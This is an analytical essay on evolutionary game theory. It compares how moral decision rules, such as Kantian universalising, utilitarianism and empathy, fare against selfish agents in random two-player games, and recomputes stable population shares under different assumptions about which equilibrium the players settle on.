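That earlier draft mainly compares agents who choose between two principles with agents who always maximise a fixed blend of them. The best blend of universalising and selfishness gives universalising a weight of about 0.62 and reaches 79 per cent of the maximum, compared with 86 per cent for free choice. The best blend of universalising and utilitarianism weights them equally and reaches 81 per cent. Agents who can choose between selfishness and either empathy or utilitarianism, the two pairs without universalising, do only as well as the best blend.

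Pairs of empathetic agents do exactly as badly as pairs of selfish ones. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann explain that when each agent looks after only the other, each has a partner who pursues its interests as single-mindedly as a selfish agent pursues its own. The universalising-or-empathetic rule likewise matches the universalising-or-selfish rule when everyone follows the same rule, at about 39.4, but the two rules have opposite outcomes with selfish partners.

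### Which rules can enter a selfish population

Two selfish agents earn 27.79 on average, so a rule meets the entry condition if its holders earn more than that from a selfish partner. Eight of the 31 rules meet this condition. The table leaves out three of them, which add maximin to a rule already listed and behave the same way.

| Rule | Earns from a selfish partner, w(M,S) | Selfish partner earns, w(S,M) | Earns from its own kind, w(M,M) | Stable share in the draft | Recomputed share | Everyone's earnings at the stable mix |
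|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalising | 33.29 | 49.99 | 33.31 | 25% | 24.8% | 33.3 |
| Universalising-or-maximin | 31.52 | 47.78 | 41.28 | 37% | 36.5% | 35.1 |
| Universalising-or-utilitarian | 31.58 | 49.83 | 43.27 | 37% | 36.6% | 35.9 |
| Universalising, utilitarian or selfish | 33.01 | 48.07 | 40.70 | 44% | 41.5% | 36.2 |
| Universalising-or-selfish | 34.31 | 43.87 | 39.44 | 60% | 59.5% | 37.4 |

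The recomputed shares come from the formula for x*. For the universalising-or-selfish rule, g is 34.31 − 27.79 = 6.52 and h is 43.87 − 39.44 = 4.43, so the share is 6.52/10.95, or 59.5 per cent. The only reported figure that doesn't match the recomputed value is the 44 per cent for the three-principle rule, whose payoffs give 5.22/12.59, or 41.5 per cent. The gap is too large to be rounding, but it doesn't change the order of the rules.

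Agents following any of the five rules do worse than the selfish agents they are paired with, by between 9.6 and 18.3. The rules' population shares differ partly because of how well their followers do with each other. A universalising agent gains more from entering a selfish population than a universalising-or-utilitarian agent does (5.50 against 3.79), yet ends up with a smaller share. A selfish agent gets about 50 from either type, but universalising agents get only 33 from each other, so a selfish agent does much better than they do once they are common. The universalising-or-selfish rule has both the largest gain from entering and the smallest disadvantage when common, and it is the only rule whose followers outnumber the selfish agents.

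The universalising-or-selfish rule also produces the highest average earnings in a population that includes selfish agents, where they settle at 37.4. The universalising-or-utilitarian rule produces the highest earnings if everyone follows it, but the average settles at 35.9 when the population also contains selfish agents.

None of the five rules takes over the population, because a selfish agent always earns more from a moral partner than another moral agent would. Selfish agents have the same advantage against the rules that clearly fail the entry condition, so those rules would die out even if nearly everyone followed them at the start. In this set of games, a moral rule with a clear advantage or disadvantage either coexists with selfishness or disappears, and none has a threshold like the one for tit-for-tat.

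Adding maximin rarely matters because the smaller of two payoffs is never more than the agent's own payoff, the partner's payoff or the average of the two. An agent that can already choose selfishness, empathy or utilitarianism therefore never gets a higher value by choosing maximin. The selfish-or-maximin rule ties with selfishness, at 27.79. Adding maximin to the utilitarian rule raises the simulated payoff for a matched pair from 33.33 to 33.69. This is probably a side effect of how the program breaks ties and counts equilibria, since it can't come from a change in what the agents want to do.

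The eight successful rules are exactly those that include the universalising principle and leave out empathy. Studtmann and colleagues stress the universalising principle and call deontology essential to morality, but the absence of empathy is just as consistent across the successful rules. The universalising-or-empathetic rule, for example, fails because it earns only 21.99 from a selfish partner.

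### Why utilitarian and empathetic agents fail

Against selfish partners, utilitarian agents earn 25.23 and empathetic agents 15.51. Both rules lose in games where the selfish partner has a dominant action, which make up half of the random games. The partner will take that action whatever kind of agent it meets, so a moral agent can at most match what a selfish agent would have earned.

In a game with A = 2, B = 4, C = 1 and D = 0, action 1 is dominant, so two selfish agents take it and earn 2 each. A utilitarian agent matched with a selfish one takes action 2 instead, because it loses 1 while its partner gains 2. The utilitarian then earns 1 and the selfish partner earns 4. A universalising agent compares the 2 it would earn if both took action 1 with the 0 it would earn if both took action 2, so it takes action 1 and earns 2.

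An empathetic agent makes the same sacrifice, and would make it even if its partner gained almost nothing. An exact calculation over all the random games shows that a utilitarian agent loses 3.33 on average through such sacrifices, while an empathetic agent loses 13.33.

Universalising agents also lose 3.33 in games with a dominant action, and all of that loss comes from prisoner's dilemmas. They pass the test because they gain about 8.8 in the other half of the games, where the partner's action depends on whom it faces. Utilitarian agents gain only about 0.8 in those games, and empathetic agents about 1.

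In the stag hunt, for example, a universalising agent hunts stag no matter what, so a selfish partner does best to join in, and both get 4. A utilitarian agent hunts hare if its partner does, so the pair still has three equilibria. If these are equally likely, the utilitarian agent averages 1.96, slightly less than the 2 a selfish agent would average with the same partner.

The maximin rule fails for a different reason. A maximin agent earns only 24.27 from selfish partners, even though it never gives anything up in a game with a dominant action. In the earlier hawk-dove game it always plays dove, so a selfish partner plays hawk and leaves it with 0. Two selfish agents average 1.56 in that game if their three equilibria are equally likely. A universalising agent also gives way there but recovers the loss in stag hunts. The maximin agent doesn't recover it, because it hunts hare when its partner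 does.

An agent following a combined rule makes a sacrifice if any one of its principles favours it. Empathy favours a sacrifice whenever the partner would gain enough, even if every other principle counts against it. This would explain why adding empathy always makes a rule fail that would otherwise pass. The utilitarian principle does less damage. The utilitarian-or-selfish rule earns 27.23 from a selfish partner and only just fails.

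### A stricter test gives a different list

Avataneo and colleagues studied similar games, also with random matching and agents who can see each other's preferences, and found different winners. Their moral bonuses represent the five principles of moral foundations theory, a psychological theory by Jonathan Haidt and others:

- Care rewards whichever action leaves the partner best off.
- Sanctity rewards the universalising action.
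- Fairness rewards the action that makes the two payoffs more equal.
- Loyalty rewards helping a partner who takes the universalising action and hurting one who doesn't.
- Authority rewards getting ahead of the partner.

A principle passes the test in a given game only if no newcomer can do better, whatever the newcomer's preferences and whichever equilibrium it reaches with the existing population. Fairness and Loyalty pass in every kind of game. Care fails in hawk-dove, and so does Sanctity, the principle closest to the universalising rule.

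In the prisoner's dilemma, every principle except Authority can pass, but only if the bonus is exactly the right size. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the bonus for cooperating with a cooperator must be 2. With a smaller bonus, members of the population would defect against each other. With a larger one, they would keep cooperating with a newcomer who sometimes defects, and the newcomer would earn more than they do. A universalising agent, which cooperates whatever its partner does, therefore fails this test.

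The two results are compatible. Studtmann and colleagues average over all games, so a universalising agent's gains in stag hunts can make up for its losses in prisoner's dilemmas and hawk-dove. Avataneo and colleagues test each game separately, so gains in one can't offset losses in another, and they allow any newcomer, not just a selfish one. Their list also includes loyalty, which tells an agent to help or harm its partner depending on how that partner behaves. None of the five base rules that Studtmann and colleagues tried is like this, and the universalising principle is essential to success against selfishness only among the rules they tried.

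## In which games does the moral rule gain, and how much depends on the way selfish pairs settle?

Agents who follow the universalising rule make up a quarter of the population in the simulation by Studtmann and colleagues. The rule's advantage comes almost entirely from coordination games such as the stag hunt, where two selfish agents often miss the outcome both prefer. How often they miss it, and therefore the 25 per cent figure, depends on which equilibrium they are assumed to play.

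### The exact share

Studtmann and colleagues estimated the average payoffs by simulation, but a short calculation gives the exact values for the universalising rule. When independent random numbers, uniform between −1 and 1, are ranked by size, the averages for each rank are evenly spaced. The larger of two numbers averages 1/3, the largest of three averages 1/2, and four numbers in descending order average 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. Payoffs in this section are on the original −1 to 1 scale, not in hundredths.

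Swapping the action labels doesn't change a game, so suppose that A is larger than D. The universalising agent then takes action 1 whatever its partner does.

- Two universalising agents both get A, the larger of two random numbers, so w(M,M) = 1/3.
- A selfish agent that meets a universalising one can choose between A and C. It takes the larger, and since A already exceeds D, this is the largest of three random numbers. So w(S,M) = 1/2.
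- The universalising agent in that encounter gets A if A is larger than C, and B otherwise. A is the largest of A, C and D in two cases out of three, and averages 1/2 in those cases. In the remaining case the agent gets B, which has nothing to do with the other three numbers and averages 0. So w(M,S) = 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.
- Two selfish agents have a dominant action in half of all games. Their payoff there is the larger of two random numbers, which averages 1/3. In the other half there are three equilibria. The two without randomising also pay 1/3 on average, and the mixed one pays 0. If all three are equally likely, the average in these games is 2/9, so w(S,S) = 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/9 = 5/18.

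The average payoff in mixed equilibria is zero because each coordination game can be paired with an equally likely one whose mixed equilibrium gives the opposite payoff. If the first game has payoffs A, B, C, D, the second has payoffs −B, −A, −D, −C. For example, a stag hunt with payoffs 0.8, 0, 0.2, 0.2 gives each player 0.2 in the mixed equilibrium, and its counterpart, with payoffs 0, −0.8, −0.2, −0.2, gives each player −0.2. The same pairing works for anti-coordination games.

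| | Exact value | Simulated value |
|---|---|---|
| w(M,M) | 0.3333 | 0.3331 |
| w(M,S) | 0.3333 | 0.3329 |
| w(S,M) | 0.5000 | 0.4999 |
| w(S,S) | 0.2778 | 0.2779 |
| Stable moral share | 25% | 24.8% |

The gain from entering, g, is 1/3 − 5/18 = 1/18, and the selfish agents' advantage with moral partners, h, is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The moral share is therefore (1/18)/(1/18 + 1/6) = 1/4.

Universalising agents earn 1/3 from either type of partner, so their average earnings don't depend on the mix of types in the population. Selfish agents earn more on average as universalising agents become common, rising from 5/18 in an all-selfish population towards 1/2 and passing 1/3 when a quarter of the population universalises.

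### Where the advantage comes from

The same method gives the averages for each kind of game. For instance, a lone cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma always gets the lowest of the four payoffs, which averages −0.6.

| Kind of game | Share of games | w(M,S) | w(S,S) | w(S,M) | w(M,M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dominant action | 5/12 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1/12 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
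| Coordination | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.222 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Anti-coordination | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.222 | 0.467 | −0.067 |

The columns for w(M,S) and w(S,S) show how the two types do with selfish partners. In games with a shared dominant action, they behave identically. A universalising agent does worse than a selfish one by 0.4 in each prisoner's dilemma, but these are only a twelfth of all games, so the loss is 0.033 when averaged over all games. On that same basis, it loses another 0.006 from anti-coordination games and gains 0.094 from coordination games, nearly two and a half times the combined loss.

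Capraro, Rodriguez Lara and Ruiz Martos (2020) describe cooperation in the stag hunt as risky but not costly. An agent that expects its partner to hunt stag does best to hunt stag too, and the only risk is that the partner hunts hare instead. A universalising agent always hunts stag, which removes this risk for a partner who knows its rule. Two selfish agents have no such assurance. If they play each of the three equilibria equally often, they average 0.222, when they could have had 0.6.

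The result for anti-coordination games is more surprising, because a universalising agent always acts predictably and a selfish partner exploits this. In hawk-dove, for example, the universalising agent always yields. But selfish pairs waste so much in the mixed equilibrium that they average only 0.222, and in a third of anti-coordination games the universalising agent's action earns it more than its partner gets.

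Once universalising agents are common, anti-coordination games such as hawk-dove limit their spread far more than prisoner's dilemmas do. In these games, two universalising agents take the same action when they should take different ones, and average −0.067. A selfish agent in place of one of them would get 0.467. Weighted by how often these games occur, the difference gives selfish agents an advantage of 0.133, compared with 0.033 from defecting on cooperators in prisoner's dilemmas. Anti-coordination games therefore account for four fifths of what stops the universalising rule from spreading further, and prisoner's dilemmas for one fifth.

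### How selfish pairs settle

Whether agents play a Nash equilibrium, and which one, are the two questions that motivate much of evolutionary game theory, according to a survey by Mailath (1998). Here, which equilibrium they play affects only one of the four averages, the one for selfish pairs, w(S,S). A universalising agent has a single best action by its own standard, and its selfish partner has a single best response to it, so a mixed pair has only one equilibrium. Two universalising agents also have only one.

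The table shows the moral share under several assumptions. A "pure" equilibrium is one in which neither player randomises. The "safer" equilibrium of a coordination game is the one whose action does better against a partner who is equally likely to take either action.

| Selfish pairs in coordination games | Selfish pairs in anti-coordination games | w(S,S) | Moral share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Mixed | 0.167 | 50% |
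| Either pure one, equally likely | Mixed | 0.250 | 33% |
| All three, equally likely | All three, equally likely | 0.278 | 25% |
| Safer pure one | Mixed | 0.283 | 23% |
| Better pure one | Mixed | 0.317 | 9% |
| Either pure one, equally likely | Either pure one, equally likely | 0.333 | 0% |
| Better pure one | Either pure one, equally likely | 0.400 | 0% |

In the second-to-last row, selfish pairs earn exactly what a universalising agent earns from a selfish partner. The moral rule therefore gains nothing by entering, and at any share above zero it earns less than selfishness, because selfish agents still earn more from moral partners than universalising agents do.

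A simple formula covers the rows where the same assumption applies to both kinds of game. Suppose that selfish pairs play the mixed equilibrium with probability m and otherwise either pure one with equal probability. The moral share is then

m / (1 + m).

Setting m to 1/3 gives the 25 per cent in the simulation. If selfish pairs ended up in the mixed equilibrium only one time in ten, the share would be 9 per cent.

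The assumption that all equilibria are equally likely is hard to defend in a stag hunt, because any small disturbance destroys the mixed one. The mixed equilibrium of hawk-dove, by contrast, is stable in a population of identical agents, who have no way of agreeing on which of them should yield. The best case for the rule's survival therefore rests on the three rows that combine pure equilibria in coordination games with mixed ones in anti-coordination games. In those rows, the moral share is between 9 and 33 per cent.

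Where it falls in that range depends on how well selfish agents coordinate. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced the formal distinction between the better and the safer equilibrium, argued in 1988 that rational players of a stag hunt would choose the better one. In 1995 Harsanyi changed his position and made safety the criterion. Evolutionary models also tend to favour the safer equilibrium. Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, showed in 1993 that if agents usually switch to the action with the highest payoff but occasionally make a mistake, the population spends almost all its time in the safer equilibrium as mistakes become very rare. In models where agents imitate each other, the population can end up in the better equilibrium instead.

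Selfish agents may also find ways to coordinate that these models leave out. In *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*, Curry and Roemer (2012) discuss Arthur Robson's idea of the secret handshake. Some agents in a population of hare hunters start giving a signal before the game, and hunt stag only when their partner gives it too. These agents do as well as everyone else with ordinary partners and better with each other, so they spread. In a stag hunt nobody gains by giving the signal and then hunting hare, so the improvement lasts. But if selfish agents reach the better equilibrium this way, they no longer need universalising partners, and the moral share drops to at most 9 per cent.

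Anti-coordination games are harder, because the two agents have to do different things. A coin toss that both can see would be enough, with one agent yielding on heads and the other on tails. Selfish pairs who used such a coin would earn 1/3 on average in these games instead of 0. Using the coin would eliminate the universalising rule, even if selfish pairs only picked at random between the two pure equilibria in stag hunts.

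The rule thus depends on selfish agents coordinating badly with each other, not only on their being selfish. Studtmann and colleagues attribute its success to the poor results of selfish agents in general. Most of these results come from an assumption about equilibria, which they describe as well justified but open to modification.

### Do universalising agents take over in coordination games?

If every game were a coordination game, the universalising rule would do much better than 25 per cent. With known types, a universalising agent gets the best payoff from either kind of partner, while a selfish agent gets it only from a universalising partner. As long as selfish pairs sometimes fail to coordinate, selfish agents always earn less, and universalising agents take over.

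John Roemer reached a similar conclusion in his 2019 book *How We Cooperate*. He calls agents who universalise "Kantians" and agents who play Nash equilibria "Nashers", and claims that "in games of pure coordination, Kantians drive Nashers to extinction". In *Do Kantians drive others to extinction?*, Laslier (2020) models selfish agents who adjust their behaviour over time and shows that Kantians need not drive them to extinction.

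In one example of a stag hunt, two stag hunters get 1 each and two hare hunters get 0 each. If one partner hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter gets −1 and the hare hunter gets 0.5. When a fraction T of all hunters in the population hunt stag, hunting stag earns 2T − 1 on average and hunting hare earns T/2, so stag is the better choice when T is above two thirds.

Kantians always hunt stag, and whether they take over depends on how selfish agents play. If selfish agents play the mixed equilibrium and hunt stag two thirds of the time, the presence of any Kantians raises the overall share of stag hunters, T, above two thirds. Hunting stag then has a higher payoff than hunting hare, so Kantians take over. If selfish agents always hunt hare, Kantians take over if they start as more than two thirds of the population and die out if they start as less.

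Laslier objects that selfish agents wouldn't stick to either policy but would switch to whichever had the higher payoff. The model therefore has two replicator equations, one for the share of Kantians and one for how often selfish agents hunt stag. Selfish agents respond to the population as a whole, not to their particular partner, so the model is one of hidden types.

Let k be the share of Kantians and q the frequency with which selfish agents hunt stag, so that T = k + (1 − k)q. Kantians earn more than selfish agents by

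(1 − q)(3T/2 − 1),

and the frequency q rises or falls with the sign of 3T/2 − 1 as well. If T starts below two thirds, selfish agents hunt hare more and more often, Kantians are left hunting stag alone, and they disappear. If T starts above two thirds, Kantians spread at first, but selfish agents also learn to hunt stag. Once they all do, the factor (1 − q) is zero and Kantians have no advantage left. The population then contains both types, and everyone hunts stag.

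How far Kantians get before this happens depends on how fast selfish agents learn. Let v be the speed at which selfish agents change tactics, relative to the speed at which agents change type, and let q be the share of selfish agents who hunt stag at the start. Solving the two equations together shows that, if stag hunting wins, the ratio of Kantians to selfish agents is multiplied by (1/q)^(1/v). Suppose half the population is Kantian and 40 per cent of selfish agents hunt stag at the start, so that T is 0.7. If selfish agents learn five times faster than types change, the Kantian share rises from 50 to about 55 per cent. If they learn five times more slowly, it reaches 99 per cent. Laslier expects fast learning to be the normal case, since changing tactics takes less time than becoming a different kind of agent.

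If selfish agents instead start by hunting stag 30 per cent of the time, T is 0.65 and the Kantians die out, even though they started as half the population. So the outcomes in Laslier's model match Roemer's prediction only if selfish agents never try hunting stag.

The mix that survives in this model is also less stable than the mixes described earlier. When everyone hunts stag, both types earn the same at any ratio, so nothing restores the Kantian share if chance reduces it. Kantians do make stag hunting easier to reach. Without them, selfish agents have to hunt stag more than two thirds of the time for the habit to spread. When half the population is Kantian, that threshold falls to one third.

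Both arguments hold under their own assumptions about selfish behaviour. Universalising agents take over if selfish agents recognise them but fail to coordinate among themselves. If selfish agents only learn what does best on average, whether Kantians survive depends on the starting point. In *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, Roemer (2020) acknowledged having been unclear about whether Kantian optimisation is a rational way to act or a moral one.

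### How common can prisoner's dilemmas be?

When payoffs are random, one game in twelve is a prisoner's dilemma, because two of the 24 possible orders of the four payoffs produce that game. The share is the same for any continuous distribution, not just the uniform one, if all four payoffs are drawn independently from it. Prisoner's dilemmas become more common only if the payoffs are related, as they would be if the same kind of conflict kept recurring.

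Suppose that a share d of all encounters are prisoner's dilemmas and the other kinds of game keep their relative proportions. With all equilibria equally likely, a universalising agent gains 16/165, or about 0.097, per encounter outside prisoner's dilemmas and loses 0.4 in each prisoner's dilemma. It can enter a selfish population only if

(1 − d) × 16/165 > 0.4d,

which means that d must be below 8/41, or about 20 per cent. The stable moral share is (8 − 41d) / (20(1 − d)) up to that point.

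| Prisoner's dilemmas as a share of encounters | Stable moral share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 8.3% (random payoffs) | 25% |
| 15% | 11% |
| 19.5% or more | 0% |

Even without any prisoner's dilemmas, universalising agents stay in the minority, because they still do badly with each other in anti-coordination games.

The limit of 20 per cent again assumes that selfish pairs play all equilibria equally often. If they always played the mixed equilibrium, the universalising rule could enter if prisoner's dilemmas made up less than 35 per cent of encounters. If they played the better equilibrium in coordination games and the mixed one in anti-coordination games, the limit would be 12 per cent, not far above the frequency of prisoner's dilemmas with random payoffs. If they played the better equilibrium in coordination games and pure equilibria in anti-coordination games, the rule could not enter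 even if prisoner's dilemmas never occurred.

### Does a universalising agent have to lose to a free-rider?

In all of these calculations, a universalising agent cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas even with a partner who is certain to defect. Other ways of universalising lead to smaller losses. Sloev and Lianos (2026) show this for a two-person public goods game in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*.

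Suppose each person receives the total of both contributions minus half the square of their own. A selfish person contributes 1 whatever the other does, so two selfish people earn 1.5 each. They would earn 2 each if both contributed 2. An agent that picks the best common contribution therefore contributes 2, and earns only 1 when its partner is selfish.

In Roemer's version of universalising, a Kantian instead considers whether it would want both players to multiply their contributions by the same factor. It chooses a contribution at which no such change would raise its own payoff. With a selfish partner who contributes 1, the Kantian contributes about 1.62. It loses less than the agent who gives 2, but still earns less than a selfish agent would in its place.

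Sloev and Lianos keep this test but apply it only to what each person contributes above the selfish level of 1. A selfish partner contributes nothing extra, so multiplying its extra contribution by any factor changes nothing. The Kantian would be the only one contributing extra and would not gain from it, so it contributes 1 as well. When two Kantians meet, doubling or halving changes both extra contributions, and they can settle on 2 each.

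| How the agent universalises | Contribution with a selfish partner | w(M,S) | w(S,M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best common contribution | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Common factor, counted from zero | 1.62 | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| Common factor, counted from the selfish level | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In every case w(M,M) is 2 and w(S,S) is 1.5. The agents in the first two rows fail the entry condition and die out. Those in the third row earn as much from selfish partners as selfish agents do, and more from each other, so they spread from any share above zero.

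This result depends on two Kantians choosing the better of their two equilibria, since contributing nothing extra also passes their test. It also requires a reason for measuring contributions from the selfish level, and Sloev and Lianos leave it to later work to explain how agents would come to choose that reference point. A sceptic could say that the moral content now lies in the choice of reference point. An agent that contributes extra only with partners who do the same behaves like a conditional cooperator, whatever reasoning it uses. Curry and Roemer assume the same behaviour directly in the prisoner's dilemma, where their Kantians play the Nash equilibrium whenever they recognise a selfish partner, because that partner won't universalise in return.

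If universalising agents defected against selfish partners in prisoner's dilemmas and otherwise behaved as before, they would avoid the loss of 0.033 per game across the random games, and selfish agents could no longer exploit them in those dilemmas. With all equilibria equally likely, g would rise from 1/18 to 4/45 and h would fall from 1/6 to 1/10. The stable moral share would then be 8/17, or 47 per cent.

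## Why does a rule that permits selfishness win the largest share?

Universalising agents do badly with each other in games like hawk-dove, because they always take the same action when only one of them should yield. Allowing them to act selfishly solves most of that problem and raises their stable share against selfish agents from 25 to 60 per cent, the largest that Studtmann and colleagues found for any rule. In prisoner's dilemmas, however, the resulting agents oddly cooperate with selfish partners and defect against unconditional cooperators.

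### What the agent does in each kind of game

An agent with the universalising-or-selfish rule picks an action and a principle together, so it has four options. The table shows how it values each one, with the numbers for the earlier prisoner's dilemma in brackets.

| Option | Partner takes action 1 | Partner takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Universalise and take action 1 | A (3) | A (3) |
| Universalise and take action 2 | D (1) | D (1) |
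| Be selfish and take action 1 | A (3) | B (0) |
| Be selfish and take action 2 | C (5) | D (1) |

In the first two rows, the partner's action makes no difference. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann call a principle with this property "strictly deontological".

Suppose again that A is larger than D. If the partner takes action 2, the agent can get at least A from action 1 but only D from action 2, so it takes action 1. If the partner takes action 1, the agent compares A with C. So if A is larger than C, the agent takes action 1 whatever its partner does, and if C is larger than A, it does the opposite of its partner.

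In stag hunts A is larger than C, so the agent always hunts stag, just as a pure universaliser does.

In prisoner's dilemmas C is larger than A. A selfish partner always defects, so the agent cooperates, values the outcome at 3 and gets 0. With an unconditional cooperator it defects and gets 5. Two agents with this rule have three equilibria. In two of them, one cooperates while the other defects, for an average of 2.5. In the third, each cooperates with probability

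(A − D) / (C − D),

which is one half here and pays 2.25.

Studtmann and Gouri Suresh, who first analysed this agent, compare its values to moral emotions. When it universalises, it values defecting against a cooperator at 1 despite gaining 5, which resembles guilt, and cooperating with a defector at 3 despite getting 0, which resembles forgiveness. They favour the mixed equilibrium because a moral rule should require the same of everyone. In that equilibrium the agent values its situation at 3, as if both players had cooperated, but its material payoff is lower and can fall below that of mutual defection. For example, if a lone cooperator got −6 instead of 0, its material payoff would be 0.75, less than the 1 each player gets when both defect.

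Their agent also uses these probabilities with every partner, so it earns 0.5 from a defector. In the later simulation, it responds to its partner's rule, so it cooperates with a selfish partner every time.

The selfish option helps in hawk-dove, where a pure universaliser always yields to a selfish partner and gets 0 while the partner gets 4. An agent that may also be selfish can end up in either role, and a third, mixed equilibrium favours it. The agent values yielding at 2 whatever its partner does, because it can yield on the universalising principle. The partner therefore has to yield 60 per cent of the time to keep the agent indifferent between yielding and fighting, whereas 33 per cent would be enough with a selfish opponent. The agent earns 1.73 in this equilibrium and its partner earns 0.67. Across all three equilibria, the agent averages 1.91 and the selfish partner 1.56.

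### Where the extra share comes from

The table shows where the two rules differ, based on an exact calculation over the random games with all equilibria equally likely. It leaves out coordination games and games with a shared dominant action, because both rules earn the same in those. Payoffs are in hundredths from here on, except in worked examples.

| Kind of game | Rule | w(M,S) | w(S,M) | w(M,M) |
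|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Universalising | −60 | 60 | 20 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Universalising-or-selfish | −60 | 60 | 2.2 |
| Anti-coordination | Universalising | 20 | 46.7 | −6.7 |
| Anti-coordination | Universalising-or-selfish | 24.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |

In anti-coordination games, a selfish agent earns 22.2 from a universalising-or-selfish partner, the same as it would earn from another selfish agent. It can no longer count on its partner to give way. The universalising-or-selfish agent does slightly better than its selfish partner in these games, so its one-on-one loss comes entirely from prisoner's dilemmas.

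This rule wins a larger share than pure universalism mainly because it reduces selfish agents' advantage with moral partners from 16.68 to 4.43. Averaged over all games in the simulation, selfish agents get 43.87 from the rule's followers, compared with 49.99 from pure universalisers. Pairs of followers earn 39.44, compared with 33.31 for pairs of pure universalisers. These two differences contribute almost equally to the reduction. The moral agents' gain from entering rises much less, from 5.50 to 6.52. That rise alone would have increased the moral share from 25 to 28 per cent, while the reduction in the selfish agents' advantage alone would have increased it to 55 per cent.

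Studtmann and colleagues illustrate the difference between the rules with the prisoner's dilemma, in which a pure universaliser always cooperates and the more flexible agent sometimes defects. But that flexibility reduces the rule's share, because its followers exploit each other. If they cooperated with their own kind in every prisoner's dilemma and otherwise behaved as before, their share would be 69 per cent.

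Adding the utilitarian principle lowers the share of moral agents to 41.5 per cent, because it helps selfish partners more than it helps pairs who follow the rule. The rule then fails what Studtmann and colleagues call the "non-Quixote condition", that moral agents should outnumber selfish ones.

### How much depends on the choice of equilibrium

The 60 per cent figure, like the 25 per cent for pure universalisers, assumes that pairs play all equilibria equally often. In the table, this assumption affects what selfish pairs earn in anti-coordination games. For the combined rule, it also affects what the rule's followers earn, because they face several equilibria in anti-coordination games with either type of partner and in prisoner's dilemmas with each other.

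| Selfish pairs in coordination games | Other encounters with several equilibria | Universalising share | Universalising-or-selfish share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Mixed | 50% | 80% |
| All three, equally likely | All three, equally likely | 25% | 60% |
| Either pure one, equally likely | Either pure one, equally likely | 0% | 40% |
| Safer pure one | Mixed | 23% | 30% |
| Better pure one | Mixed | 9% | 0% |
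| Better pure one | Either pure one, equally likely | 0% | 0% |

If nobody plays a mixed equilibrium and selfish pairs pick at random between the pure equilibria, the combined rule still keeps 40 per cent of the population, while pure universalisers disappear.

The rule does not survive against selfish agents who always hunt stag together. Its followers lose 3.3 per game on average by cooperating with defectors in prisoner's dilemmas, and they need the stag hunts to make up for that loss. In the fifth row, pure universalisers persist at 9 per cent because they always yield in anti-coordination games. Yielding earns them 20 from a selfish partner, while the more flexible agents average only 5.6 from the mixed equilibrium.

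Frequent prisoner's dilemmas are nearly as dangerous to this rule as to pure universalising. If all equilibria are equally likely, the rule can enter a selfish population only if prisoner's dilemmas make up less than 21 per cent of encounters, compared with 20 per cent for pure universalisers. The agent never uses the selfish option in a prisoner's dilemma, so having that option doesn't reduce its loss to a defector.

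### Several moral rules at once

So far we have paired each moral rule only with selfishness, but a third rule could enter a stable mix of two. Ayoubi and Thurm test for this with hidden types, and the payoff table by Studtmann and colleagues allows a similar test with known types.

In the stable mix of universalising-or-selfish and selfish agents, everyone earns 37.4, and a few newcomers with any other rule would earn no more than that. Newcomers with the three-principle rule (universalising, utilitarian or selfish) would earn 36.1, universalising ones 33.3, and universalising-or-utilitarian ones 32.3. Two rules that add maximin to a rule already in the mix can match 37.4.

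The reverse invasions succeed.

| Existing population | Everyone earns | A universalising-or-selfish newcomer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Universalising and selfish | 33.3 | 38.2 |
| Universalising-or-utilitarian and selfish | 35.9 | 39.5 |
| Three-principle rule and selfish | 36.2 | 38.2 |
| Universalising-or-utilitarian only | 43.3 | 48.4 |

The newcomer has an advantage in any mix of the 31 rules. A universalising-or-selfish agent earns more than an agent with any other moral rule would from the same partner, whichever rule the partner follows. This comparison excludes its own maximin version and the selfish-or-maximin rule, which behaves like plain selfishness. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of one rule's share to another's grows as long as the first rule earns more. So if all 31 rules are present at the start, in whatever proportions, the other moral rules die out. The final population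 is about 60 per cent universalising-or-selfish agents and 40 per cent selfish ones, counting the maximin versions with the rules they behave like.

The share a rule reaches against selfish agents alone is a poor guide to this outcome. Universalising-or-utilitarian agents reach 37 per cent and universalising agents 25 per cent, but the first rule does not displace the second, because each can enter a population made up of the other and selfish agents. If only these three types are present, they settle at about 26 per cent universalising-or-utilitarian, 14 per cent universalising and 60 per cent selfish, with everyone earning 36.6.

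The two moral types coexist because they do so well when paired with each other. A universaliser always takes the same action in a given game, and its partner matches that action or takes a different one, whichever gives the larger total. Together they average 45.8, the most any pair can get across these games. But once a few universalising-or-selfish agents arrive, they earn 40.1 in this three-way mix, and both of the other moral rules disappear.

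The last row of the invasion table has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, with moral rules in place of actions. If everyone follows the universalising-or-utilitarian rule, everyone earns 43.3. A newcomer whose rule permits selfishness earns 48.4 when matched with one of them, while the partner earns 32.9. But two agents who both follow the newcomer's rule earn only 39.4 each. The rule that permits selfishness takes over, and average earnings fall. They fall further, to 37.4, if selfish agents also arrive.

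By contrast, a population earns more when universalising-or-selfish agents replace pure universalisers, because pure universalisers get only 33.3 from each other.

### Share, cooperation and average earnings

Studtmann and colleagues distinguish two ways a rule can combat selfishness. It can make its followers cooperate more, or it can keep more followers in a population that also contains selfish agents. They argue that these aims conflict, because permitting selfish choices increases the rule's share of the population but reduces cooperation.

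This is correct for an individual agent. The next table gives the rate of cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas at each rule's stable mix with selfishness, again assuming all equilibria are equally likely.

| Rule | Share of population | Cooperation by its followers | Cooperation by everyone | Average earnings in all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalising | 25% | 100% | 25% | 33.3 |
| Universalising-or-utilitarian | 37% | 96% | 35% | 35.9 |
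| Universalising-or-selfish | 60% | 70% | 42% | 37.4 |

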